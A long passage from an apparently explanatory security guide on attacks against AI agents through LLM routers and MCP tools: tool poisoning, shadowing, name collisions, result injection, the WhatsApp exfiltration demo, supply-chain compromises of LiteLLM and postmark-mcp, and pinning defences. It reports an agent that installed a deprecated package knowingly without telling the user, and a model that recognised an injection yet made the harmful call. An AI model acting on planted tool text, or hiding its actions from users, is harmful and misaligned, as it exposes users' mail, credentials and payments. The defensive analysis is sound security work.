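Liu and colleagues also evaluated a policy gate that blocks whatever it can't approve, a filter for unusual answers, and a permanent log of everything the router delivered. Xie and colleagues report that the study found all three can be evaded. A log can still help a firm work out afterwards what went wrong. None of the three can keep a secret from the router, because the router reads the request before the host receives any answer to check.

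Connecting directly to the provider removes the problem but gives up the router's single account and automatic failover. A firm that already has a direct connection for its reviewer should consider using it for the agent too.

### Answers signed by the provider

*InferD* (2026) and the LiteLLM incidents below concern attacks on routers themselves; signing instead limits what any router, honest or not, can change.

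A digital signature is a code that the provider computes from the answer with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but a router without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered answer.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign only the parts of an answer that trigger actions. A small program on the user's machine would then check the signature before the agent acts. This would stop a router from changing the account number in a payment call.

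Providers would have to adopt the scheme, and neither the firm nor an honest router can do it for them. The router could still read every request and answer. A signature on the answer alone also doesn't show that the model received the firm's actual request, because a router could add an instruction to the request and then deliver the model's correctly signed answer to the altered version.

The provider could include a fingerprint of the request in what it signs, but honest routers often change requests to suit different providers. LiteLLM (2026) reports that in July 2026 two of its releases moved some of the instructions in Claude Code's requests to a different field. The answers stayed correct, but the change stopped the provider from reusing earlier work, and daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported it. A strict check would have rejected those requests, but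 it would also reject the harmless conversions that are part of a router's job.

### Routers in secure hardware

Xie and colleagues try to protect the exchange without help from the providers. Their router, AEGIS, uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the program inside the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash, which is a form of attestation.

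Before using the router, the firm reviews the published source code of the enclave program, builds it and records the hash of the build. At the start of each session, a small program on the firm's machine compares this hash with the one in the attestation and sends nothing unless the two match. The encrypted connection then ends inside the enclave, not on the operator's ordinary system. The enclave program forwards each request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer, without changing either. The operator still chooses accounts and handles billing, but can't read the exchange.

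In the team's own tests, all four attacks that Liu and colleagues describe worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay program outside an enclave. The enclave therefore accounted for about 2 milliseconds, while a call to a model takes about a second. The total delay grew with request size, reaching 52 milliseconds at 1 megabyte and 183 at 4 megabytes.

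Several risks remain:

- The operator can still see the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from such patterns in a streamed answer.
- The attestation only identifies the program, so someone still has to review the code. The core is only 851 lines long. When the team planted ten faults in test code, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.
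- The design assumes that the hardware is sound, and researchers have broken other enclaves.
- A dishonest provider or a backdoored model can still send a harmful tool call, which AEGIS will deliver faithfully.

AEGIS helps only if customers refuse to use routers without attestation, because a dishonest operator otherwise has no reason to install it. The buyers of cheap access in Liu and colleagues' sample seem unlikely to be the first to refuse.

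### The router's own software

A firm that runs its own router does not have to trust an outside operator, but it still depends on the people who write the software. A router is an attractive target because it holds the keys to all the firm's model accounts.

Ordinary bugs can expose these keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some configurations of its safety filters wrote users' keys into logs in plain text, where anyone with access to the logs could read them. Attackers also look for routers exposed to the internet. The decoy server in *InferD*, which posed as a LiteLLM router, received requests carrying a program designed to collect passwords and cloud keys. The program would have returned them in the router's normal reply, so a firm watching only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The decoy didn't run the program, so the finding is evidence only of attempted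 theft.

Attackers have also corrupted LiteLLM itself. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, links to the relevant files in both versions.

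LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. The attacker seems to have uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, and the public source code stayed clean, so reading that code would not have revealed the problem. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk because an agent framework or an MCP server could install it automatically.

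LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images. It reported that on 21 October 2026 the new process "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0. Checking the signature would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker controlled the process that produced the signature. A firm can protect itself better by staying on a version it has checked and waiting before installing a new one, though this also delays security fixes.

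## Tool descriptions and results that act as instructions

The malicious LiteLLM releases did damage by running code. A tool's author can also do damage with text alone, because the host puts every tool's description into the model's context and the model may follow any instructions in it.

Suppose the firm adds an MCP server, written by a stranger, that converts currencies. The code is harmless and has no access to the mailbox or the accounts. But the tool's description includes a notice that a new compliance rule requires all supplier payments to go to a certain clearing account. The next time the assistant pays an invoice, it may enter that account number in the firm's own payment tool, even if the invoice needs no conversion and the assistant has never used the converter.

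### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which described instructions that are visible to the model but not to the user. Hiding the instructions helps the attacker, but visible instructions work just as well if the user doesn't read them.

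Shadowing is tool poisoning aimed at another server's tool, as in the currency converter example. In a name collision, two tools have the same name, or names so similar that the agent may pick the wrong one. In result injection, the instruction is in the data a tool returns.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example in the invoice assistant | Must the agent call the attacker's tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
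| Tool poisoning | A tool's name, description or parameter definitions | The converter's description asks for the mail password as an extra parameter | Only if the tool itself has to receive the data |
| Shadowing | The same text, directed at another server's tool | The converter's description gives a new account number for payments | No |
| Name collision | A tool named like a trusted one | A second "search mail" tool receives the assistant's searches | Yes |
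| Result injection | Data that a tool returns | A supplier's email contains instructions for the assistant | No, an honest mail tool delivers the text |

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that the model reads tool descriptions while it plans, parameter definitions while it fills in a call, and results while it decides what to do next.

A name collision attack does not require a hidden instruction. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious tool called Get_Stock_Price beside a legitimate get_stock_price. A host that rejects only exact duplicates would accept both. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, lists name collisions separately from poisoned context.

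Result injection needs a different response because the tool's author may be innocent. Removing the mail server would block the fraudster's email from reaching the assistant, but also the real invoices.

### How a tool does harm without being called

A poisoned tool description stays in the context while the server is connected, so it can influence every call the model writes.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that poses as a security check. Its description contains an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model first reads the key with a legitimate file tool, without ever running the fake security check.

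This gets around several ordinary precautions. A host might restrict what an unfamiliar tool can do, but here the only call it receives is to a familiar one. Sandboxing the malicious server doesn't help, because the attack doesn't use the server's code. A log of tool calls will list only trusted tools.

Testing the tool may not reveal the problem either. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description has no visible effect until the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. The phrase resembles the trigger of a backdoored model, except that anyone who reads the tool description can find it.

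Invariant Labs demonstrated shadowing with Cursor, the coding agent. The researchers connected it to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that provided a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent every message there, even when the user had named a different recipient, and showed the change only in the details of the tool call.

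### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs published a fuller attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The user's agent, again Cursor, was connected to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker controlled a phone number and a second server, which offered a "fact of the day".

1. The user installed the second server and approved its tool, which had a harmless description.
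2. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, and the user received no notice of the change.
3. The new description claimed that outgoing WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, with recent chats attached to verify the user's identity. It told the model not to mention this.
4. When the user sent a message, the model wrote a call to the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chats added to the text.
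5. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. The box showed a phone number and what looked like a message saying "Hi". The chats came after a long run of spaces, out of sight unless the user scrolled sideways.
6. Once the user confirmed, WhatsApp delivered the chats to the attacker.

WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack because it protects messages on their way to the recipient, and the attacker was the recipient. The user could have refused, but the confirmation box hid the most important information. An unfamiliar number might have alarmed a careful user, though people who rely on their contact list rarely know numbers by heart.

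Invariant Labs says the attack could take the user's entire chat history if it was in the context. The tool description contained an instruction to copy the result of an earlier request for chats, so the leak would contain only what the agent had already loaded. The company's demonstration shows that the attack can work, but the company gave no success rate.

Two days later the company added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the trusted server returned this message with the others, and the agent leaked details of the user's contacts. *Mind Your Server* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP, argues that research has focused too much on cases where the user installs a malicious server. This experiment supports that view, since anyone with the user's phone number could have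 sent the message.

The injected message took more work because the researchers had to imitate the end of a chat record so that the instructions seemed to be outside it. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context.

Wang and colleagues think a tool result is more prominent to a model than a tool description because it is the newest text in the context. They took attacks written for tool results from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, and put them into descriptions. These attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 14% to 42% for attacks written for descriptions. But the transplanted attacks also didn't state when to act, so the test can't separate the effect of position from that of wording. It does show that an attack written for one place may fail in the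 other, so firms need to test both.

### Several servers in one context

Text from every server reaches the same model, which cannot reliably confine a server's instructions to that server's own tools. Even the least trusted server can therefore influence how the model uses the most trusted server's tools.

Each added server is another possible attacker and gives every existing attacker more to reach. If each server independently had a 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of five was malicious would be nearly 10%. That server might then misuse the tools of the other four.

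*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports a far higher, often-repeated figure: attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when five servers were connected to one agent. The article credits Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, and links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode that also credits Unit 42.

The number and the set-up match an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, who present it as their own work. They cite a Unit 42 article on a different point, which may be how the mistake began. In their tests one server was under the attacker's control, and the success rate rose with the total number of servers:

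| Servers connected | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. The table omits the number of attempts and the margins of error. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For instance, it reports that MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41%, but its results show increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points over similar tools without MCP. The 78.3% figure comes from old models in one laboratory set-up, so it shouldn't be treated as the risk of connecting five servers today.

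Zong and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they tested GPT-4.1 on 53 financial tasks, the attack success rate was 43.4% with two servers, 45.3% with three and 47.2% with four. That is one more successful attack for each added server, which could easily be chance. In their main results, the rate for the same model on financial tasks was 54.7%, so other differences between test runs seem to matter more than an extra server.

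The mechanism is clear enough, but the size of its effect is unclear. Maloyan and Namiot offer some support for the mechanism. In their tests, blocking all data flow between servers reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%, because many useful tasks involve more than one server. The same restriction would interfere with the invoice assistant, which must take details from an email and put them into a payment.

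### What the 2025 benchmarks found

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They report 1,348 test cases, although their counts by attack type add up to 1,497. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones and gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model wrote a call that would make a legitimate tool carry out the malicious action. They tested 20 settings, counting some models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning before answering and once without.

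The average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of an action the user had requested succeeded most often, at 46.7%. This is worrying for the invoice assistant, because a payment with the wrong account number is that kind of change.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, but a user might not consider it a failure.

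MCP-SafetyBench covers more types of attack and follows each task through several steps. Its 245 cases use real servers for tasks in finance, navigation, code repositories, web browsing and web search, and each contains one of 20 kinds of attack. Across 13 models, the attack success rate ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. The benchmark records only whether the user's task and the attack succeeded, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failure to follow the instruction.

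These totals include attacks in which the attacker already controls the host's messages or the user's own request. Attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time, while those from servers, which matter most here, succeeded 34% of the time. Averaging the published results over the 13 models gives these rates for three of the attacks defined above:

| Attack | Average success | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
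| Name collision | 50% | 23 |
| Result injection | 42% | 14 |
| Shadowing | 33% | 21 |

With so few cases, the order could change in another test, but name collisions often succeeded without having to persuade the model to break a rule. Zong and colleagues also added a warning to the user's request, telling the model to watch for suspicious behaviour. The overall attack success rate barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.7%, and name collisions succeeded 9 percentage points more often. A general warning doesn't help the model tell which of two similar tools is genuine.

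### Do more capable models resist better?

Results from 2025 suggested that more capable models are worse at resisting attacks. Qwen3-8B followed poisoned tool descriptions in 41.8% of cases with its reasoning mode on, compared with 14.0% with it off. In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks also tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks (a correlation of −0.57 between task success and successful defence). The real relationship may be stronger, because nearly half of those attacks aim to make the task fail, which should lower the task scores of vulnerable models.

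*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models mostly from 2024 and 2025. The five most capable models carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases. The attack failed on some weaker models because they couldn't follow its steps, so a simpler attack could still work on them.

Even with reasoning on, size alone was a poor predictor of the Qwen3 models' scores in MCPTox. From smallest to largest, they scored 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

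Newer models don't fit this pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven configurations used frameworks (ready-made software for building hosts), and one connected to the model directly. They ran 45 attack scenarios and let the tools actually execute. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of all runs, but in only 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest rate, at 49.7%.

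Opus 4.8 also issued 223 explicit refusals that mentioned the poisoned description. If each came from a separate run, it refused in about 42% of its 530 runs, a far higher rate than any in MCPTox. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so a model can recognise an attack without having been trained to stop.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports more discouraging results. It tested nine models against 25 kinds of attack, using the same surrounding software for each model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.7 (44.3%) and most often against Grok 4.3 (81.6%). They succeeded against GPT-5.5 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than against two tiny models with about 3 billion weights each (61.1% and 64.5%).

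The models rank differently on attacks through servers and tools alone. GPT-5.5 scored 61.8% on these, a little better than the tiny models' 64.9% and 70.3%, while Grok 4.3 was still worse than both tiny models at 73.9%. An overall ranking can therefore mislead a firm that mainly worries about its MCP servers.

How much newer models improve also depends on the attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on attacks made through the tools that web pages offer to agents. The newer models did better against most attacks that relied on wording, and the average success rate of one such attack fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks that relied only on the presence of a malicious tool, with no suspicious text for the model to notice, still worked 94% to 100% of the time.

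More capable models seem to be better both at following complicated instructions and at recognising bad ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the developer trained the model, and that would explain why models of similar ability differ so much in resistance. It also fits the results of CAISI's public contest, in which more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

### From a benchmark score to risk in use

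Opus 4.7 scored 44.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in studies published about a month apart. The newer model may be better, but the studies also measured different things.

| Study | Range across models | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5.1–72.8% | The model writes a harmful call to a legitimate tool |
| Zong and colleagues | 29.8–48.2% | An automatic check finds that the attacker reached the goal |
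| Birhan and colleagues | 44.3–81.6% | Depending on the attack, a check of the records or a verdict by another model |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 0.4–49.7% | The agent sends a harmful call, contacts the attacker's server or delivers a secret |

Birhan and colleagues include attacks that are invisible to the model. In one, which worked against every model, the client's connection switches to a different server below the level of the conversation. A malicious server can also report success while giving an intruder access to the computer. These attacks are real dangers to a firm, but they are weak evidence about the model's judgement. The two methods the researchers used to score six attacks gave different success rates.

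The lowest rates reported in any of the studies depend just as much on how "success" is defined. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that a secret was delivered in only 12.1% of their successful attacks, or about 3% of all runs. In most of the others, the agent sent the harmful call but the researchers recorded no contact with the attacker's server. A harmful call can do damage without that contact, for example by paying the wrong account, so 3% underestimates the total harm.

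Small changes in wording can also affect how often attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues put an "important" label in front of their malicious instructions, which raised the average success rate by 2 percentage points. But against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the label cut the success rate of attacks on a tool call's details from 47.7% to 6.4%. A real attacker would drop the label for that model and keep it for others. The researchers note that they didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than they did.

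Host software also affects how often attacks succeed. In nine of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli studied, tool poisoning succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The rate was 16.6% in Pydantic AI because it rejects tools with duplicate names, and 4.6% in AG2 because of limits on how it executes calls. The researchers found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the frameworks, so a routine update could remove the accidental protection in these two.

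Every benchmark starts with the attack already in place, so the percentages don't measure how likely a firm is to be attacked. A weak model with two well-vetted servers may be safer than a strong one that reads strangers' email and can make payments. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and a high attack success rate is a good reason to reject a model.

### Would showing the full description solve it?

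Invariant Labs' first recommendation was that hosts make tool descriptions clearly visible to users. This would help against crude attacks, because a developer who reads that a tool for adding numbers needs a private login key should notice something is wrong.

The text a user sees on screen may not match the text the model receives. Trail of Bits has shown that terminal control codes can hide instructions from the user while the model still receives them. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks include invisible characters and encoded instructions that the model can decode. To show users what the model receives, a host would have to display the raw text, mark unusual characters, and include the parameter definitions as well as the main description.

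Someone then has to read the descriptions. The public servers that Stein counted average about nine tools each, so a firm with five typical servers would have about 45 descriptions to check. Many honest descriptions also contain instructions, such as which tool to use first, so an employee who doesn't know the firm's payment procedures might mistake the line about a clearing account for an ordinary business rule.

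Automatic checks can do some of the reviewing, but they miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. At that false-alarm rate, it would raise about three false alarms over the firm's 45 tools. A knowledgeable person might do better than a pattern search, but fatigue would probably erase that advantage by the forty-fifth description.

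Even a careful reading of a tool's description won't reveal some attacks. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a harmless description and the server replaced it later. Result injection puts instructions in the data a tool returns, after the user has approved the tool. A tool whose name collides with another's can have an accurate description.

Seeing the whole call would have helped the WhatsApp user more than seeing the whole description, because the confirmation box contained the attacker's number and the stolen chats. For the invoice assistant, the host should show the complete payment before it goes out and compare the account number with the one on file for that supplier. This catches a changed account number whether it came from a tool's description, a supplier's email or a router. A new supplier has no number on file to compare, so an employee would still have to confirm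 the account number by phone.

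## Tools that change after they are approved

An employee usually approves a tool only once, whereas a host can check every payment. The approval is tied to the tool's name, so it still applies if the developer changes what the tool does the next day. MCP permits such changes, and honest developers rely on them to fix bugs and add features.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), which proposes a security extension for MCP, explains why users don't notice when an approved tool changes. After a user approves a tool, MCP clients typically don't fetch its definition again and check it before each call. If the name and version number stay the same, the client doesn't ask for approval again. In the paper's example, a developer alters the code of a desktop wallpaper tool weeks after it was approved, so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The developer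 leaves the version at 1.0, and the user sees nothing unusual.

The developer of a remote server can make such a change on their own computers without sending the user anything. With a local server, the new code must first reach the user's machine, which gives the firm a chance to stop it.

The invoice assistant's mail server could become dangerous in four ways. In a rug pull, a tool's own developer makes it harmful after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the server swapped its description. In an account takeover, an intruder publishes the harmful version under an honest developer's name. A library the mail server depends on can also change while the server's own code stays the same. The developer may also abandon the server, leaving its code unchanged and any flaws discovered later unfixed.

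### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark offers its own MCP server, with the code on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer copied that code, added a line and published the result as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email an assistant sent through the server.

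The model had no way to detect the copying, because it wrote a correct call and got back a report that the email had gone out. The copies left as part of mail that the user meant to send, so they probably caused no unusual connections. OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025), guidance from a non-profit security organisation, lists calls to unknown domains among the signs of a tampered package, but that sign was probably missing here.

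The clean versions of the Postmark-MCP package were available for about two days. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16, the first harmful one, to 17 September. That left very little time for the tool to become part of developers' daily work, which is how Koi describes it. Anyone who first installed the package after 17 September got the harmful version from the start, so for them the tool did not change after approval.

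Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the reports of the theft to 25 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record, followed a day later. The malicious code had been available for about eight days before these public warnings. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but it stayed on machines that already had it and could keep copying mail.

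Nobody has established how many users lost data. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and has a commercial reason to guess high because it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and the number of users is probably lower.

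Postmark called the package an impersonation. The company had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and it said its own email service was unaffected. A firm that looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would have found no mention of it, even on the first day, when the code was still harmless.

### When someone else publishes the update

An honest developer's tool can still become malicious if an attacker gains access to the account used to publish it. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes an attacker who took over one maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including "debug" and "chalk", small tools that a great many JavaScript programs use.

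The attacker was after cryptocurrency wallets and may not have been thinking about agents. But the official MCP software kit for JavaScript and TypeScript depended indirectly on these packages, so servers built with the kit did too, often without their developers knowing. Stacklok, which makes software for running MCP servers, scanned npm-based servers and found a significant percentage at risk.

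Later attackers did target agents. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads from package to package, infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal AI coding assistants' keys. Google (2026) has high confidence that very large attacks on open-source packages grew substantially in 2025 and early 2026, and expects other attackers to copy them.

### Pinned servers that still changed

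The usual precaution is pinning, which means telling the computer to run only one exact version of a tool. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the network security company Corelight in which pinning a server didn't stop its dependencies from changing. One server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its version number never changed. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

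A developer usually declares a program's dependencies loosely, for example as "version 2 or later". When a launcher sets up the program, it picks the newest packages that fit. Pinning the server's version keeps the developer's own code from changing, but the launcher can still install newer versions of the dependencies.

A lockfile closes this gap by listing every package the program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies, with an exact version for each. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains that a good lockfile also records a hash of each package's contents, so the installation fails if someone has replaced the files under the same version number. The developers of one server in Corelight's lab had supplied such a lockfile, but uvx, a common launcher, ignored it.

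Version labels can be unreliable too, because the owner of a GitHub repository can move a label such as "v2.3" to different code. In a post about the networking project Cilium, CNCF (2026) recommends referring to code by its full commit hash, which identifies one exact revision. It also warns that a pinned build is still compromised if it fetches a compromised dependency.

Zorz reports no malicious package among the changes on Corelight's workstation, so the tests show exposure, not an attack. The launcher mostly reused a stored copy of the server but rebuilt it about every two days. If one of the server's packages had been compromised for 40 minutes, as LiteLLM was in March 2026, the chance of a rebuild during that time would have been about 1.5%. Among 1,000 such workstations, about 15 would have installed the malicious code.

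An infection on this machine would have been serious because its MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

Corelight also reviewed a non-random sample of 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies from a public registry. Some of the 23 do this at every launch, and others only when someone installs them or builds an image. The second group is much less exposed. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one affected server, but he didn't say how many he had talked to.

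The remedy worked in a small trial. Corelight pinned each of five servers to a specific commit, installed them once from lockfiles with hashes, started them directly and turned off their update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of installed packages never changed.

### Servers that nobody maintains

Tests for unwanted changes don't flag an abandoned server, because its code no longer changes. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reported a Glow Labs study of how such servers get onto developers' machines. In one session, a developer asked a coding agent to set up a GitHub server. Instead of the server GitHub maintains, the agent chose an older example server from Anthropic. The example server's repository has a notice that it will get no more security updates.

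Glow Labs examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one that its makers advise people to stop using. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern occurred in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, among other products.

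The study left out every session in which the agent chose a maintained server, so the 98% doesn't show how often training data leads agents to choose a deprecated one. If agents installed servers in 10,000 sessions and picked a deprecated one in 100, the training data would account for 98 bad choices, or about 1% of all sessions. If they picked a deprecated one in 5,000 sessions, it would account for 4,900, or 49%. Help Net Security also doesn't give the number of transcripts, so the margin of error is unknown.

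The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. This shows that the packages are still widely used, but not that agents chose them, because an old configuration that fetches a server again also adds to the total.

The researchers found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. An injected instruction can make the server start any program on the machine, so a user who approved web browsing has in effect approved that too. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

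Telling the agent to check a package first may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The packages are also hard to remove from the registry. npm lets an owner withdraw a package only if it has few downloads, a single owner and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server doesn't qualify, because it had six owners and 185,239 downloads in one week.

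Glow sells software that protects users' computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Firm Glow Launches With $180M in Funding at $1.2B Valuation*, and one remedy its researcher proposes is buying protection from a security company. The 98% figure depends on Glow's own reading of transcripts it chose, but the flaws and the archive notice don't depend on the company's word.

### Hashes, signatures and renewed consent

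A lockfile covers code on the firm's own machine, but with a remote server the firm can only check what the server sends. When an employee approves a tool, the host can store a hash of its definition (the name, description and parameters). It can then compare hashes whenever the server resends the definition, and require new approval if they differ. This check would have caught the new description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

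ETDI adds signatures and version numbers to this idea:

1. The developer signs the tool's definition, which includes its version and the permissions it needs.
2. The client checks the signature with the developer's public key, and can hide or block a tool that fails.
3. If the version is new, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. It also asks if the version is the same but the hash of the definition has changed.
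4. After approval, the client stores the new version, hash and permissions.

The tool's definition can also include a hash of its API contract, which formally describes the requests the underlying service accepts. A change to the contract then requires a new version and a new approval.

These checks do not cover the tool's code. The wallpaper tool could start searching the user's documents without any change to its definition or contract. The hash would still match, so the client would not prompt the user. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have passed in the same way, since Koi found no other change in that version. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that could block the tool's access to the files, but they acknowledge that it works only if every access goes through it. They provide sample code but no measurements of how many attacks the system stops.

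Other systems sign or pin the server itself. The registry in ToolHive, Stacklok's open-source platform, signs servers and verifies where they came from, according to Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026). Docker, whose software packages programs in isolated containers, ties each local server in its MCP catalogue to a specific commit. These measures can stop a stranger from swapping the files, but a developer who turns malicious can still sign a malicious version.

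Suppose the firm has approved version 2.3 of its mail server, which runs locally. The developer might publish a version 2.4 that secretly copies all mail to himself. An intruder might use the developer's account to publish a 2.4 whose description includes an instruction for the assistant to send payments to a new bank account. Someone might release a version of a date-reading library the server uses that steals the mailbox token. Or the developer might stop maintaining version 2.3 and leave a known flaw unfixed.

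| Safeguard | Developer's 2.4 copies mail | Intruder's 2.4 has a new description | New date library steals the token | Abandoned 2.3 has a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version number | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | No help | No help |
| Lockfile with hashes | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | No help |
| Definition hash and renewed consent | No help | Asks the employee again | No help | No help |
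| ETDI | No help if the definition stays the same | Rejects it if the intruder lacks the signing key | No help | No help |
| Check for known flaws and deprecation | Works once someone reports it | Works once someone reports it | Works once someone reports it | Works if a public record exists |

The lockfile is the most effective defence here because the server is local. If the server were remote, the defences in the first two rows would not help, and the definition hash would be the main defence against a changed description. The last row also has a gap, because the flaws that Glow Labs found have no entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a scanner that relies on that catalogue would miss them.

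Renewed consent also depends on someone reading the request. If the firm has 45 tools and each definition changes twice a year, an employee will see up to 90 requests a year, nearly all of them for harmless changes. Showing only the changed words would help, because a new line about a bank account is easier to notice there than in a full description.

### How long to wait before updating

Pinning also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 of the packages were older than those the launcher would have installed that day, including some that were important for security. Bishop Fox, a security firm, advises reviewing a package again before moving to a new version, which delays the fixes further.

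A firm can also wait before installing updates, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. A one-day wait would have kept out LiteLLM's malicious releases of March 2026. With a seven-day wait, a firm would have installed postmark-mcp version 1.0.16 on 24 September, the day before the reports. A fourteen-day wait would have been long enough, but applying it to every update also leaves each newly announced flaw unpatched for fourteen days, while attackers can read about it.

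A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes quickly. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Before installing a fix, the firm should confirm the flaw in an independent record, because an intruder who controls a developer's account can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

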